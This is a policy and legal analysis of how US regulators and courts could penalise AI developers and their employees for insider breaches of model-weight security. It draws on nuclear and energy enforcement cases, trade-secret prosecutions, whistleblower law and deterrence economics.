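Version B probably fails the test, because the engineer used her access to help a competitor at her employer's expense. But the test varies. Justia's *CACI No. 3722. Scope of Employment*, a model instruction for California juries, covers injury claims. In those cases, an employer can be liable for harm that arose from the job even if the employee wasn't trying to serve the employer, though not for everything employees do during working hours. A person harmed by the stolen model might use this rule to seek damages from the developer, but it is uncertain whether a court would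 apply it to a civil penalty.

Attribution also affects what the company "knew", which can determine when daily penalties start. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what an employee knows about matters within her authority. They usually make an exception if she is working against the company, because she is unlikely to tell it what she knows. On this reasoning, the company in Version A knew of the breach from the first day, while the company in Version B did not know of the theft. The company could then owe 40 days of penalties for the less harmful breach. A legislature could avoid this by disregarding the violator's own knowledge, as with the EPA's reporting deadline.

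### Rules that make attribution easier

Legislatures and agencies can replace the general rule with a simpler one. The NRC's policy is to hold licensees responsible for the acts of their employees and contractors, regardless of whom the acts were meant to benefit.

Under California's SB 53, the answer may depend on how the developer worded its frontier AI framework. If the framework promises that no employee *can* move weights alone, and the engineer in Version B did so, the company broke its promise, whatever her motive. If the framework promises only that employees *will not* copy weights to personal devices, the company can argue that only she broke the rule. A court might then have to apply the general test. A promise about controls is therefore easier to enforce against the company than a promise about how its staff will behave.

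### When the NRC excuses an isolated act

The NRC can record a wilful violation at its lowest severity level in an inspection report without issuing a formal notice or a fine. The company doesn't even have to reply in writing. The August 2025 edition of the NRC policy sets four conditions for this:

- The company found the violation and promptly told NRC staff about it, if no rule already required a report.
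- The person who committed it had a low-level job and was not one of the company's officials.
- The act appears isolated, no manager was involved, and poor oversight did not cause it.
- The company responded firmly enough to show other employees and contractors that the violation was serious.

The head of the agency's enforcement office must also approve.

In Version A, the company's audit found the breach, so the company could meet the first condition by promptly telling the regulator. The engineer manages nobody, which helps the company meet the second condition, but a regulator adapting these conditions for AI developers could also ask what the employee had access to.

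The oversight condition would cause the most argument. The NRC treats a history of isolated wilful violations, or a lack of adequate audits or supervision, as evidence of poor oversight. The developer could point to the audit that caught the engineer. An inspector could answer that switching off the limit should have set off an alarm on the first day, but it went unnoticed for 40 days. If three other engineers had bypassed the same limit in the past two years, each breach might look isolated, but together they would suggest that the company tolerated bypasses.

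A theft like Version B could also meet all four conditions if a junior engineer acted alone and the company reported her at once. However, this leniency applies only to violations at the lowest severity level, and it would be hard to classify the loss of a frontier model's weights at that level.

### The Energy Department's fines for lost secrets

The closest existing scheme to a penalty for losing model weights comes from the US Department of Energy, which relies on private contractors to run nuclear weapons laboratories and other sites. A regulation called Part 824 lets the department fine contractors that break its rules on protecting classified information. The department chose not to apply these fines to the loss of sensitive unclassified information, so Part 824 does not cover an AI developer's ordinary commercial weights.

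Under the *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (eCFR, 2005), a contractor is liable if it or one of its employees violates a requirement. It is normally also liable for violations by its subcontractors' employees. The maximum penalty is $187,668 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

The scheme has three severity levels. The base penalty is 100 per cent of the maximum at level I, 50 per cent at level II and 10 per cent at level III. The department can take off up to half of the base if the contractor finds the violation and promptly reports it. It can take off up to another half for good corrective action, or add up to half if the correction is slow or barely adequate. If *B* is the daily base penalty, *r* is the reduction for reporting and *c* is the adjustment for correction, the daily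 penalty is

*B* × (1 − *r* − *c*),

where *r* runs from 0 to 0.5 and *c* from −0.5 to 0.5.

If a similar regulator placed Version A at level II and charged the developer for all 40 days, the daily base penalty would be $93,834.

| How did the company respond? | Total penalty for 40 days |
|---|---|
| It reported promptly and corrected the problem very thoroughly | None |
| It earned no reduction and no increase | About $3.8 million |
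| It didn't report and corrected the problem badly | About $5.6 million |
| The regulator used the statutory maximum because the breach was wilful | About $7.5 million |

The range is wide because the policy gives officials so much discretion. They can waive the penalty entirely for some violations that a contractor reports itself, but not for wilful ones. The ordinary reductions do not exclude wilful violations, so a wilful violation could still end without a fine.

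For the NRC, one condition for leniency is that managers were not involved in the violation. Under the eCFR text, the Energy Department may raise the severity if managers were involved, but will not lower it on the grounds that they weren't. Otherwise, contractors might benefit from keeping managers away from security work. The NRC also refuses leniency if poor supervision caused the violation, which narrows the difference between the two agencies. For an AI developer, the Energy Department's approach seems safer, since it gives executives no reason to avoid learning how engineers get around controls.

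### The Los Alamos case

In September 2005, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, began scanning classified documents into a searchable archive. Jessica Quintana, a young archivist employed by a subcontractor, worked on the project in a secure "vault-type room." On October 17, 2006, police went to her home on an unrelated matter and found laboratory documents and a flash drive. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reports that 1,001 of the 1,219 pages and four of the dozen storage devices she had taken were classified as secret.

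Quintana said she took the material home to catch up on work and then forgot about it, according to The UCSD Guardian. If that is true, her motive was close to that of the engineer in Version A, but she took the secrets off the premises, like the engineer in Version B.

Friedman, the Energy Department's inspector general, found in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* that the worker appeared to have consciously disregarded her security training, but he also found serious failures by the laboratory. After a breach in 1999, the Energy Secretary had ordered laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified files to unclassified devices. Yet the laboratory had not disabled any of the ports that people could use to copy data from the classified computers in her room. It had also given her access to a high-speed printer she didn't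 need, in a room so noisy that colleagues couldn't hear it running.

The investigators disagreed about the main cause. To Friedman, the worker's violations appeared to be the root cause. The laboratory's operator called her deliberate violation of at least 11 security requirements the "direct" cause, but said the root cause was its own inconsistent management of security. Energy Secretary Bodman described the operator's analysis and the department's own conclusion in *Compliance Order Requiring Classified Information Security Corrective Measures* (2007), and wrote that proper management attention could have prevented the incident.

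A change of operator complicated the question of who was responsible. The University of California had run the laboratory since 1943, but Los Alamos National Security, a consortium that included the university, took over on June 1, 2006. In July 2007 the department proposed fining the university $3 million and the consortium $300,000. GovTech's *Department of Energy Initiates Formal Enforcement Action in Los Alamos National Laboratory* describes the $3 million fine as the highest the department had ever assessed.

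The university objected that a subcontractor's employee had committed the breach and that it no longer ran the laboratory when the breach came to light. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, rejected both arguments. Its *Final Notice of Violation* (2007) blamed deficient controls that the university had set up, and kept the fine at $3 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big nuclear fine proposed for UC* (2007), the laboratory's failures included leaving USB ports on its computers despite an earlier pledge to remove them, not following its rules for escorting contract workers, and not physically searching staff.

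In December 2007 the NNSA (2007) accepted $2.8 million from the university, almost half of its $5.8 million management fee for 2006. The university accepted responsibility and dropped its request for court review of the fine, so no judge ruled on its arguments. According to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, the consortium paid its $300,000 fine. Investigators said the consortium had inherited the weaknesses but done nothing to correct them.

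Bodman also ordered the consortium to review past security failures, bring its computer systems up to the required standard and have independent assessors check the work, all by fixed dates. Each violation of the order could cost up to $100,000 a day. The eCFR rules allow such an order even if the contractor has broken no existing requirement, as long as it has put classified information at risk. An AI regulator with this power could order a developer to require a second approval for changes to data limits, then fine the developer if it ignored the order.

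The Los Alamos fines were for weaknesses that the operators had created or left in place. If an authority took the same approach to AI, a developer could not avoid a penalty by showing that an outside contractor's employee had moved the weights. Selling the business or handing over a data centre before anyone discovered the breach would not necessarily protect the developer either.

### A fine after an attempted sale

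A case in Tennessee was closer to Version B. A worker at a former uranium enrichment plant stole classified material and tried to sell it to what he thought was a foreign government. The buyer was part of an FBI sting, and the worker later went to prison. CBS News' *FBI Sting Nabs Janitor Selling Nuke Parts* identifies him as Roy Lynn Oakley, a former janitor at the plant.

Oakley was plainly not trying to benefit his employer, Bechtel Jacobs, but the Energy Department still proposed fining the company $562,500 in 2010 (ElectricNet, *Department Of Energy Cites Bechtel Jacobs For Classified Information Security*, 2010). The department cited the company for lacking an effective security system, running self-assessments that missed the weaknesses, and failing to mark classified material. It thought it unlikely that anything sensitive had reached a foreign government, and acknowledged that the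 company had quickly made effective corrections.

By the same reasoning, the developer in Version B could owe a penalty even though it did not share the engineer's intent. An authority would have to show, for example, that one person could copy the weights without approval, or that nobody reviewed transfers by departing staff.

### Four kinds of insider violation

The table below combines the general attribution rule, the NRC's criteria and the Energy Department's cases. No authority has adopted it. It uses the NRC's severity levels, from I (most serious) to IV, to grade the company's violation rather than the employee's guilt.

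| Type of violation | Intent | Who benefits? | What did the company fail to do? | Likely severity for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut by junior staff | Deliberate or careless, with no wish to cause harm | The employee and the company, through faster work | Stop one person from bypassing the control, or notice quickly | IV if a reliable safeguard remained and the act was isolated; otherwise III |
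| Bypass that managers ordered or tolerated | Deliberate, or careless disregard by managers | Mainly the company | Make its own managers follow the rules | II or III; I if serious harm followed or nearly did |
| Theft for gain or for a state | Deliberate and usually hidden | The thief and the recipient | Limit access, require a second approval or monitor transfers | I or II if weak controls let the weights out; possibly no penalty if controls were sound |
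| Disclosure to expose wrongdoing | Deliberate, to inform an authority or the public | The public, if the concern is justified | Provide a safe way to report concerns, or correct the wrongdoing | None for a lawful report to an authority; up to I if the weights became public |

A shortcut is more serious when a manager ordered it, even if the technical breach is the same. If a team leader told the engineer in Version A to ignore the limit and finish that night, other engineers may have been told the same thing, and the regulator can no longer assume that the problem was limited to one server. The company would also find it hard to deny knowing about the violation.

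Disclosures meant to expose wrongdoing need the most care, because the NRC's leniency conditions and the Energy Department's cases don't address them. An analyst who gives the attorney general logs showing that the company hid a breach has probably caused no security lapse. If she posted the model's weights online to prove that security was poor, anyone could copy them, and her good motive would not reduce the danger. The company's penalty should then depend on why she was able to take the weights out, just as it would if a thief had taken them.

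Sorting violations by motive is also difficult, because logs don't record why someone moved the weights, and a thief has reason to claim that she only wanted to finish an experiment. An authority can more reliably check whether overriding the limit required two approvals, whether an alarm worked and how long the company took to respond. This is a reason to base most of the company's penalty on its controls and to use motive mainly to adjust it.

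### Does a fine punish the victim?

In Version B, an engineer the developer trusted has taken an asset that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Fining the developer can seem like fining a shopkeeper for being robbed. The engineer may have deceived her managers for months, and a penalty on the company costs her nothing. The University of California made a similar objection at Los Alamos, arguing that somebody else had committed the breach.

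The argument for counting an employee's deliberate violation against the company is that only the company can set the controls. It chooses who can read the weights, how many people must approve a transfer and whether an engineer can switch off a limit. Outsiders whom a stolen model might harm have no say in these decisions. The Energy Department likewise argues that its contractors are best placed to find and correct security problems. If the Los Alamos laboratory had closed the computer ports as it had promised, Quintana could not have copied files through them, though she might still have taken printed pages out of the building.

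This reply justifies penalizing a company for controls it neglected, but not for every theft. Suppose the developer in Version B required two approvals, tested its alarms and reviewed transfers every day, and the engineer got past these controls by blackmailing a colleague. The company would learn little from a fine. The Energy Department's policy allows for such cases, because the department does not ordinarily cite contractors for matters outside their control.

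Hindsight makes that line hard to draw. After a theft, investigators can almost always name a measure that would have prevented it, so a company that made reasonable choices may look negligent. They may also find lapses that had little to do with the theft. Classification markings, for instance, probably would not have stopped Oakley from selling what he took. An authority can reduce the problem by publishing the required controls in advance and asking whether the company had them in place the day before the theft.

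## What sanctions can reach the employee?

Under US nuclear law, regulators can ban a person from the industry for deliberately breaking the rules. AI has no comparable penalty. An engineer who steals model weights can go to prison, but one who knowingly switches off a safeguard to speed up her employer's work will probably face nothing worse than losing her job.

### The nuclear rule on deliberate misconduct

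The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a "deliberate misconduct" rule for individuals. The eCFR text for reactors bars an employee from deliberately doing anything that puts the plant's operator in breach of a rule, an order or its licence, or that would have done so "if not detected". It also bars her from knowingly giving the NRC or the operator false information about anything important.

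"Deliberate" is narrower here than "wilful" is for companies, because careless disregard is not enough. But the employee doesn't need to know the law. If her act put the operator in breach, she need only have known that she was violating the operator's own procedures or policy. This avoids the difficulty that *McLaughlin* creates for Version A, where the engineer knew she was breaking a company rule but may not have known she was breaking a legal one. If her employer had held a licence that required the limit on outgoing data, the rule would cover her.

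The NRC's deliberate misconduct rule also covers contractors and suppliers. The agency's *Deliberate Misconduct by Unlicensed Persons* extended it to six more groups, including licence applicants. By 2014 the rule appeared in 12 parts of the agency's regulations, according to the NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014).

The NRC's mildest formal sanction against an individual is a notice of violation, and its harshest is an order barring the person from licensed work, usually for a fixed number of years. It does not normally fine individuals, but its policy makes an exception for people who release safeguards information, which is protected detail about a site's defenses.

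In January 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) barred David Geisen from NRC-licensed work for five years. He had been an engineering manager at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 the plant's owner assured the agency that the reactor could safely keep running. A few months later, workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC accused Geisen of knowingly helping to mislead it about earlier inspections. He had since moved to a plant in Wisconsin, but the order still took effect immediately.

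In 2007, a federal jury convicted Geisen of making false statements. But an NRC licensing board cancelled the bar in 2009, after more than three and a half years, because it was not convinced that he had known the statements were false. The jury could convict him for deliberately avoiding the truth, but the NRC's misconduct rule required actual knowledge. The NRC later proposed adding deliberate ignorance to the rule, but the rule still requires actual knowledge.

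### What would an AI version need?

A ban on nuclear work is effective because every US nuclear plant needs a licence and would put it at risk by employing a banned person. Nobody keeps a register of people cleared to handle model weights, and no agency can order an AI developer not to employ someone who has breached security in the past.

A legislature that wanted to bar people from certain work would first have to define that work. "AI work" is too broad, since it would cover much of the software industry. A bar on access to the unreleased weights of models above the 10^26 threshold would target the danger more closely. Developers would have to check a list of barred people before granting that access, and Geisen's case suggests that an accused engineer needs a quick hearing. The law would also need to place a duty on the developer that an engineer could cause it to breach. SB 53's duty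 to follow a frontier AI framework could serve, but only where the framework contains a clear promise about weights.

A bar on working for frontier developers could hurt an employee far more than a fine. An engineer who earns $1 million a year at a frontier developer and could earn $300,000 elsewhere would lose $3.5 million over five years. However, she could reduce that loss by taking a job abroad or with a developer just below the threshold for coverage.

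### The tools that exist now

The table lists what US law offers today. Most of the entries concern theft.

| Tool | What somebody has to prove | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Usually nothing, as most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason | Loss of the job and of shares that have not vested |
| Civil suit for trade secret theft | Improper acquisition, disclosure or use of a trade secret | Court orders and compensation, plus up to twice the compensation again if the theft was wilful and malicious |
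| Criminal theft of trade secrets | Intent to benefit somebody other than the owner, and intent or knowledge that the owner would suffer | 10 years in prison and normally a $250,000 fine per count |
| Economic espionage | Theft of a trade secret, intending or knowing that it would benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years and $5 million per count |
| Federal computer misuse law | Taking information from a computer, or a part of one, that the person had no right to enter | Five years for a first offence involving valuable information |
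| Export law, criminal | A wilful export without a required licence | 20 years and $1 million per violation |
| Export law, civil | An export without a required licence | $374,474 or twice the transaction value per violation |

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Because of the second condition, the case against the engineer can depend on how well her employer protected the information. If a developer let anybody copy its weights, a thief could argue that they were not a trade secret.

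### Xuechen Li and the civil courts

Dismissal is quick but has little effect on an employee who is leaving anyway. Employees usually keep their vested shares unless a contract allows the company to take them back. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges that Li sold about $7 million of his shares three days before he quit.

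xAI sued him for breach of contract, trade secret theft, fraud and violation of a California computer law. A judge issued a temporary restraining order on September 2, 2025, just 22 days after the company found the transfer. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that Li could not take any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. For one person and one employer, the order did much the same as a nuclear bar, and much faster than a criminal trial could have done.

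It also weakened xAI's separate case against OpenAI. Because Li never started work there, xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used his files. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed that suit in February 2026 and said xAI might have claims against some former employees, according to heise online's *No plausible claim*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed it again on June 15.

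The developer in Version B could face the same choice. If it stopped the engineer from joining the competitor, it might have no claim against the competitor, because merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation under California law. Beck Reed Riden add that it is very hard for a plaintiff to show from outside that stolen code shaped a rival's model. Stolen weights might be easier to trace, since an expert with access to both sets could compare them directly. The developer would have to persuade a court to grant that access.

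Li could still face prosecution. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes his lawyer's concern that parts of the restraining order could force him to incriminate himself. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a criminal charge or a final result in xAI's suit against him.

### Linwei Ding and the criminal courts

A jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The espionage counts carried the longer maximum sentence, 15 years each, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that the government didn't need to show that a foreign state had sponsored the theft. It did have to show that Ding intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit.

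On August 20, 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind when he copied the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the evidence suggested that Ding meant to make money from that government only from late 2023 onwards. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he applied that year to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government. An engineer who took weights for a start-up and thought of a government buyer a year later might likewise escape an espionage conviction for the copying.

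The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that the sentence also included two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while NDTV Profit, relying on the broadcaster KQED, reports $25,000.

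Seven counts of trade secret theft carry a maximum sentence of 70 years. The standard sentencing range in Ding's case was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the theft. Ding's lawyers had argued for that range because, they said, Google suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Someone who stole model weights could make the same argument, because the developer would still have its own copy. The main reason to worry about stolen weights is the danger to outsiders, which is not a loss to the owner.

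Other engineers have received longer and shorter sentences. Peter Kisang Kim got eight months for taking chip secrets to a Chinese start-up, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Chenguang Gong got 46 months and a $100,000 fine for stealing missile detection technology, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Anthony Levandowski, who took files on self-driving cars from Google, got 18 months, a $95,000 fine and an order to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of the sentence.

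The US government is appealing against Ding's espionage acquittals, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, and on four firms that it linked to Zhisuan's funding. One of them, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The department relied on a 2023 law on trade secret theft. It first used that law in February 2026, against a Russian citizen and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The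 law applies only to foreign persons, so the department can use it to punish whoever receives stolen weights abroad, but not an employee who is a US citizen or, like Ding, a permanent resident.

### Computer misuse and export offences

Hacking laws are poorly suited to insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant had not broken the federal computer misuse law when he looked up a licence plate for money in a database he was allowed to search for work. A person "exceeds authorized access" when she enters files or folders that are closed to her, not when she uses open ones for a bad purpose. If the engineer in Version B had permission to read the weights, copying them for a competitor is theft but probably not computer misuse. It could be both if she borrowed a colleague's account to reach them.

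California's computer law is broader. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and copies data without permission, even if they were allowed to use the computer. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Export law applies to individuals as well as companies. After a conviction, the Commerce Department can also deny a person export privileges for up to ten years. This is the closest tool in the table to an occupational ban, although it restricts exports rather than access to models.

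### The gap in Version A

On the first day of Ding's trial, his lawyer told the jury that "you can be a bad employee" and that being one is not a crime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The argument failed for Ding, but the engineer in Version A does seem to be a bad employee who has not committed a crime.

The employee took nothing for herself or a competitor, so neither trade secret theft nor espionage fits what she did. Federal computer misuse law would require proof that she entered a system she was not allowed to access. Export law matters only if the transfer needed a licence.

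The California computer law comes closest to reaching the engineer, because she copied data without permission. It exempts acts reasonably necessary to an employee's assigned work, but her employer could argue that its own rule shows the copying was not necessary. Even so, a prosecutor would have to be willing to charge her over a file that never left the company, and her employer would probably prefer to keep the matter quiet.

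The remaining sanction is dismissal, but the employer might choose not to dismiss a productive engineer. If it does dismiss her, her next employer may never learn why she left.

The civil penalties in the frontier AI laws apply to developers, not their employees. The FRONTIER Act would punish individuals for wilfully defying an emergency order but not for violating a framework. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), targets foreign entities that extract a model's abilities by querying it, so it would not cover an American engineer who bypassed a control at work.

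### Should the state fine individuals?

A personal penalty would fall on the person who made the decision. A developer racing its rivals may accept a fine in order to move faster, or may owe nothing if it finds and fixes the breach. In Angelucci and Han's model, leniency for employers who report works best alongside full punishment for the employee. At present, authorities may have no punishment they can apply to the employee.

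A $10,000 fine means little to an engineer with millions of dollars in shares, and her employer could quietly pay it for her. A law could forbid reimbursement, but a ban on her access to model weights would be harder to get around because nobody else can serve it for her.

Personal penalties also discourage people from admitting mistakes. Suppose the engineer regrets the transfer on the second day. She faces a $50,000 fine if she confesses or if the audit catches her, and she thinks the audit has a 60 per cent chance of finding the copy. Confessing would cost her $50,000, while staying silent would cost her $30,000 on average. If she stays silent, the copy remains exposed for weeks longer. Waiving the penalty for a prompt confession would remove this incentive only if staff trusted the promise, and some would still fear dismissal.

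Junior employees may take the blame, because logs show which engineer typed a command but not which team leader set an impossible deadline. The NRC barred Andrew Siemaszko, a systems engineer at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, from NRC-licensed work for five years. He said his employer had fired him for raising safety concerns, and his supporters called him a scapegoat, but a jury later convicted him of misleading the agency. Outsiders can't easily tell which account of such a case is right, and a large company has better lawyers than its engineers do.

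The nuclear rules' requirement of actual knowledge is a sensible limit because it protects people who misunderstand a rule or make an honest error. A law for AI developers would also need to cover managers who order employees to bypass security controls, or the penalty would fall mostly on those with the least power to refuse.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An analyst who copies security logs to report a breach to the attorney general has deliberately moved confidential files. If personal penalties covered any unauthorised transfer, her employer could accuse her of the same kind of breach.

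SB 53 bars retaliation against a covered employee who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. SB 53 doesn't list journalists as recipients, and it doesn't protect contractors or staff without a safety role.

Federal trade secret law covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. It gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not stop a developer from ending a contractor's assignment, and it does not excuse breaking into files the person had no right to open.

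Whistleblower laws do not protect an employee from the consequences of her own breach. If a security analyst in a covered role disabled a security limit and then reported it, SB 53 would prohibit the company from dismissing her for the report. The company could still dismiss her for disabling the limit if it could prove it would have done so without the report. Nuclear law is stricter, because an employee who deliberately causes a violation without direction from her employer loses the federal protection against retaliation. A new AI law could apply that rule to people who post model weights online to prove a point, while expressly exempting those who give an authority only the records it needs.

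## How large must a penalty be to change a developer's conduct?

A fine deters a company only if breaking the rule would cost it more, on average, than following it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 paper, set out the standard model of this choice. In it, a person breaks a rule if he expects to be better off that way than by using his time and money for something else. For a company that cares only about its average costs, a penalty deters when

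*p* × *f* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance of having to pay, *f* is the fine and *g* is what the company gains by not complying.

If a control on access to model weights costs $20 million a year, and a developer without it has a 10 per cent chance of being fined each year, the fine has to exceed $200 million for the control to be cheaper than the expected fine. If the chance is 6 per cent, the earlier estimate of how often an authority would learn of a breach like Version A, the fine has to exceed $333 million. At 1 per cent, it has to exceed $2 billion.

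The gain is less than the price of the control if the control also saves the company money. If the control prevents $6 million a year in theft losses, as in the earlier externality example, *g* is $14 million, and a fine above $140 million is enough at a 10 per cent chance. The gain may far exceed the price if the control slows research.

A fine has less effect if companies that comply may have to pay it too. Suppose the authority fines every developer that loses its weights, and the control cuts the yearly chance of a loss from 10 per cent to 5. Buying the control then only halves the expected fine, so the fine has to exceed $400 million. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observed that convicting innocent people encourages crime for the same reason. This is another reason not to fine a developer merely for losing its weights.

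In Version A, the company chose how easily an engineer could switch off the limit, though it didn't choose the breach itself. Suppose that requiring a second approval would cost $2 million a year, and that without it an engineer bypasses the limit once every two years. If the authority learns of 6 per cent of these bypasses and each of those costs the company $40 million, the FRONTIER Act's maximum for 40 days, penalties average $1.2 million a year. The company would therefore not pay for the second approval unless the authority learned of more than 10 per cent of bypasses. At California's maximum of $3 million for three violations, it would not pay even if the authority learned of every bypass, because penalties would average only $1.5 million a year.

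### Certainty or severity?

Doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect on *p* × *f* as doubling the fine, but it costs the state more. Becker pointed out that catching offenders takes police and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. In Becker's model, certainty deters more than severity only for offenders who like taking risks, though judges commonly believe that certainty is the stronger deterrent.

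There are limits to how far a regulator can raise fines to save money on enforcement. A company cannot pay more than it has, and Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is severe. Stigler added that if minor assault and murder carry the same punishment, the law gives an attacker no reason to stop at assault. Similarly, a developer that faces a ruinous fine for a late report has little more to lose by falsifying its logs.

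Managers may also give less weight to a fine that could arrive after they have left. The Commerce Department's export enforcement bureau wants ten years instead of five to bring a case, according to Alvarez & Marsal. The longer limit would raise the chance of a fine without new inspectors, but some fines would come even later.

The chance of having to pay can be very small in practice. In 2024 HHS, the federal health department, resolved 28,228 complaints under the health privacy rules, and nine of them ended in a payment. It also completed 797 compliance reviews, of which 13, or 1.6 per cent, ended in a payment. Those 13 payments came to about $8.8 million, an average of $11,000 across all 797 reviews. Many complaints involve no violation, so these are not the odds for a company that has broken the rules. But the department was short of investigators and began no audits that year.

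A regulator with only a few frontier developers to watch could cheaply raise the chance of a fine. Ten inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. If they raised that chance from 5 to 20 per cent, the fine needed to get a developer to pay for the $20 million control would fall from $400 million to $100 million.

### Fines compared with revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The table compares several maximum penalties with that figure. The last column gives the largest yearly gain that each penalty would outweigh if the developer had a 10 per cent chance of incurring it.

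| Maximum penalty | Amount for OpenAI | Share of a year's revenue | Largest gain it outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | 0.002%, or about ten and a half minutes | $100,000 |
| $1 million a day for a year, as in the FRONTIER Act | $365 million | 0.73% | $36.5 million |
| A cap of 2% of revenue, as in RAND's sketch | $1 billion | 2% | $100 million |
| The EU's AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | $150 million |

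All but the first would make the $20 million control worth buying. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would do so only if the breach lasted more than 200 days and the court imposed the maximum for every day.

The deterrence condition does not include revenue. A $1 million fine is trivial for OpenAI, but a 10 per cent chance of paying it would still persuade the company to file a report that cost $50,000 to prepare. Revenue matters when larger companies gain more from breaking the rule. If a security control slowed OpenAI's work enough to cost it 0.5 per cent of its revenue, the company would gain $250 million a year by not using the control. With the same 10 per cent chance of a fine, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter the company, which is more than any fine in the table.

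A percentage cap, by contrast, can be too low to deter a small developer. If 2 per cent of its revenue is $10 million, the developer saves money by skipping the $20 million control even if it is certain to pay the penalty.

Legislators also have to define revenue. Forlini explains that annualised revenue is an informal measure that extends sales over a quarter, a month or even a day to a full year. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026), but Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. Audited accounts for a completed year would be a safer basis, though they understate a fast-growing company's current size.

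Revenue is also different from profit. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, so a $1 billion fine would equal about eight days of that shortfall. According to Forlini's source, the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. It could pay the fine, although it would not want the expense while it was struggling to complete a funding round.

Actual fines have rarely come close to these percentages. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, calculate that the largest federal health privacy settlement, $16 million from the insurer Anthem in 2018, was 0.018 per cent of the company's annual revenue. The largest fine under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), €1.2 billion for Facebook's owner Meta, was 0.96 per cent of Meta's. The same shares of OpenAI's revenue would be about $9 million and $480 million.

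### Do fines improve security?

Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid and health records. Regulators used penalties sparingly, mainly to prompt repairs, and companies usually had a chance to fix the problem before being penalized. The researchers could not say which design gives the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are.

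They did find that companies complied less when the authority lacked legal power or did not check. For years the electricity industry's own body had voluntary reliability and security rules, which some companies did not fully follow. In 2005 Congress gave that body the power to penalise companies that broke the rules. This history suggests that voluntary rules were not enough, but it doesn't show how large the penalties had to be.

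The GDPR offers a better test, because it took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) found that the GDPR cut a measure of stolen data on illicit markets by 60 per cent, using a "difference-in-differences" design, which compares the change among those a law affects with the change among those it does not. Fabio Motoki and Jedson Pinto studied American companies and found that breaches became less likely after the law, a drop equivalent to ten fewer a year, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity*.

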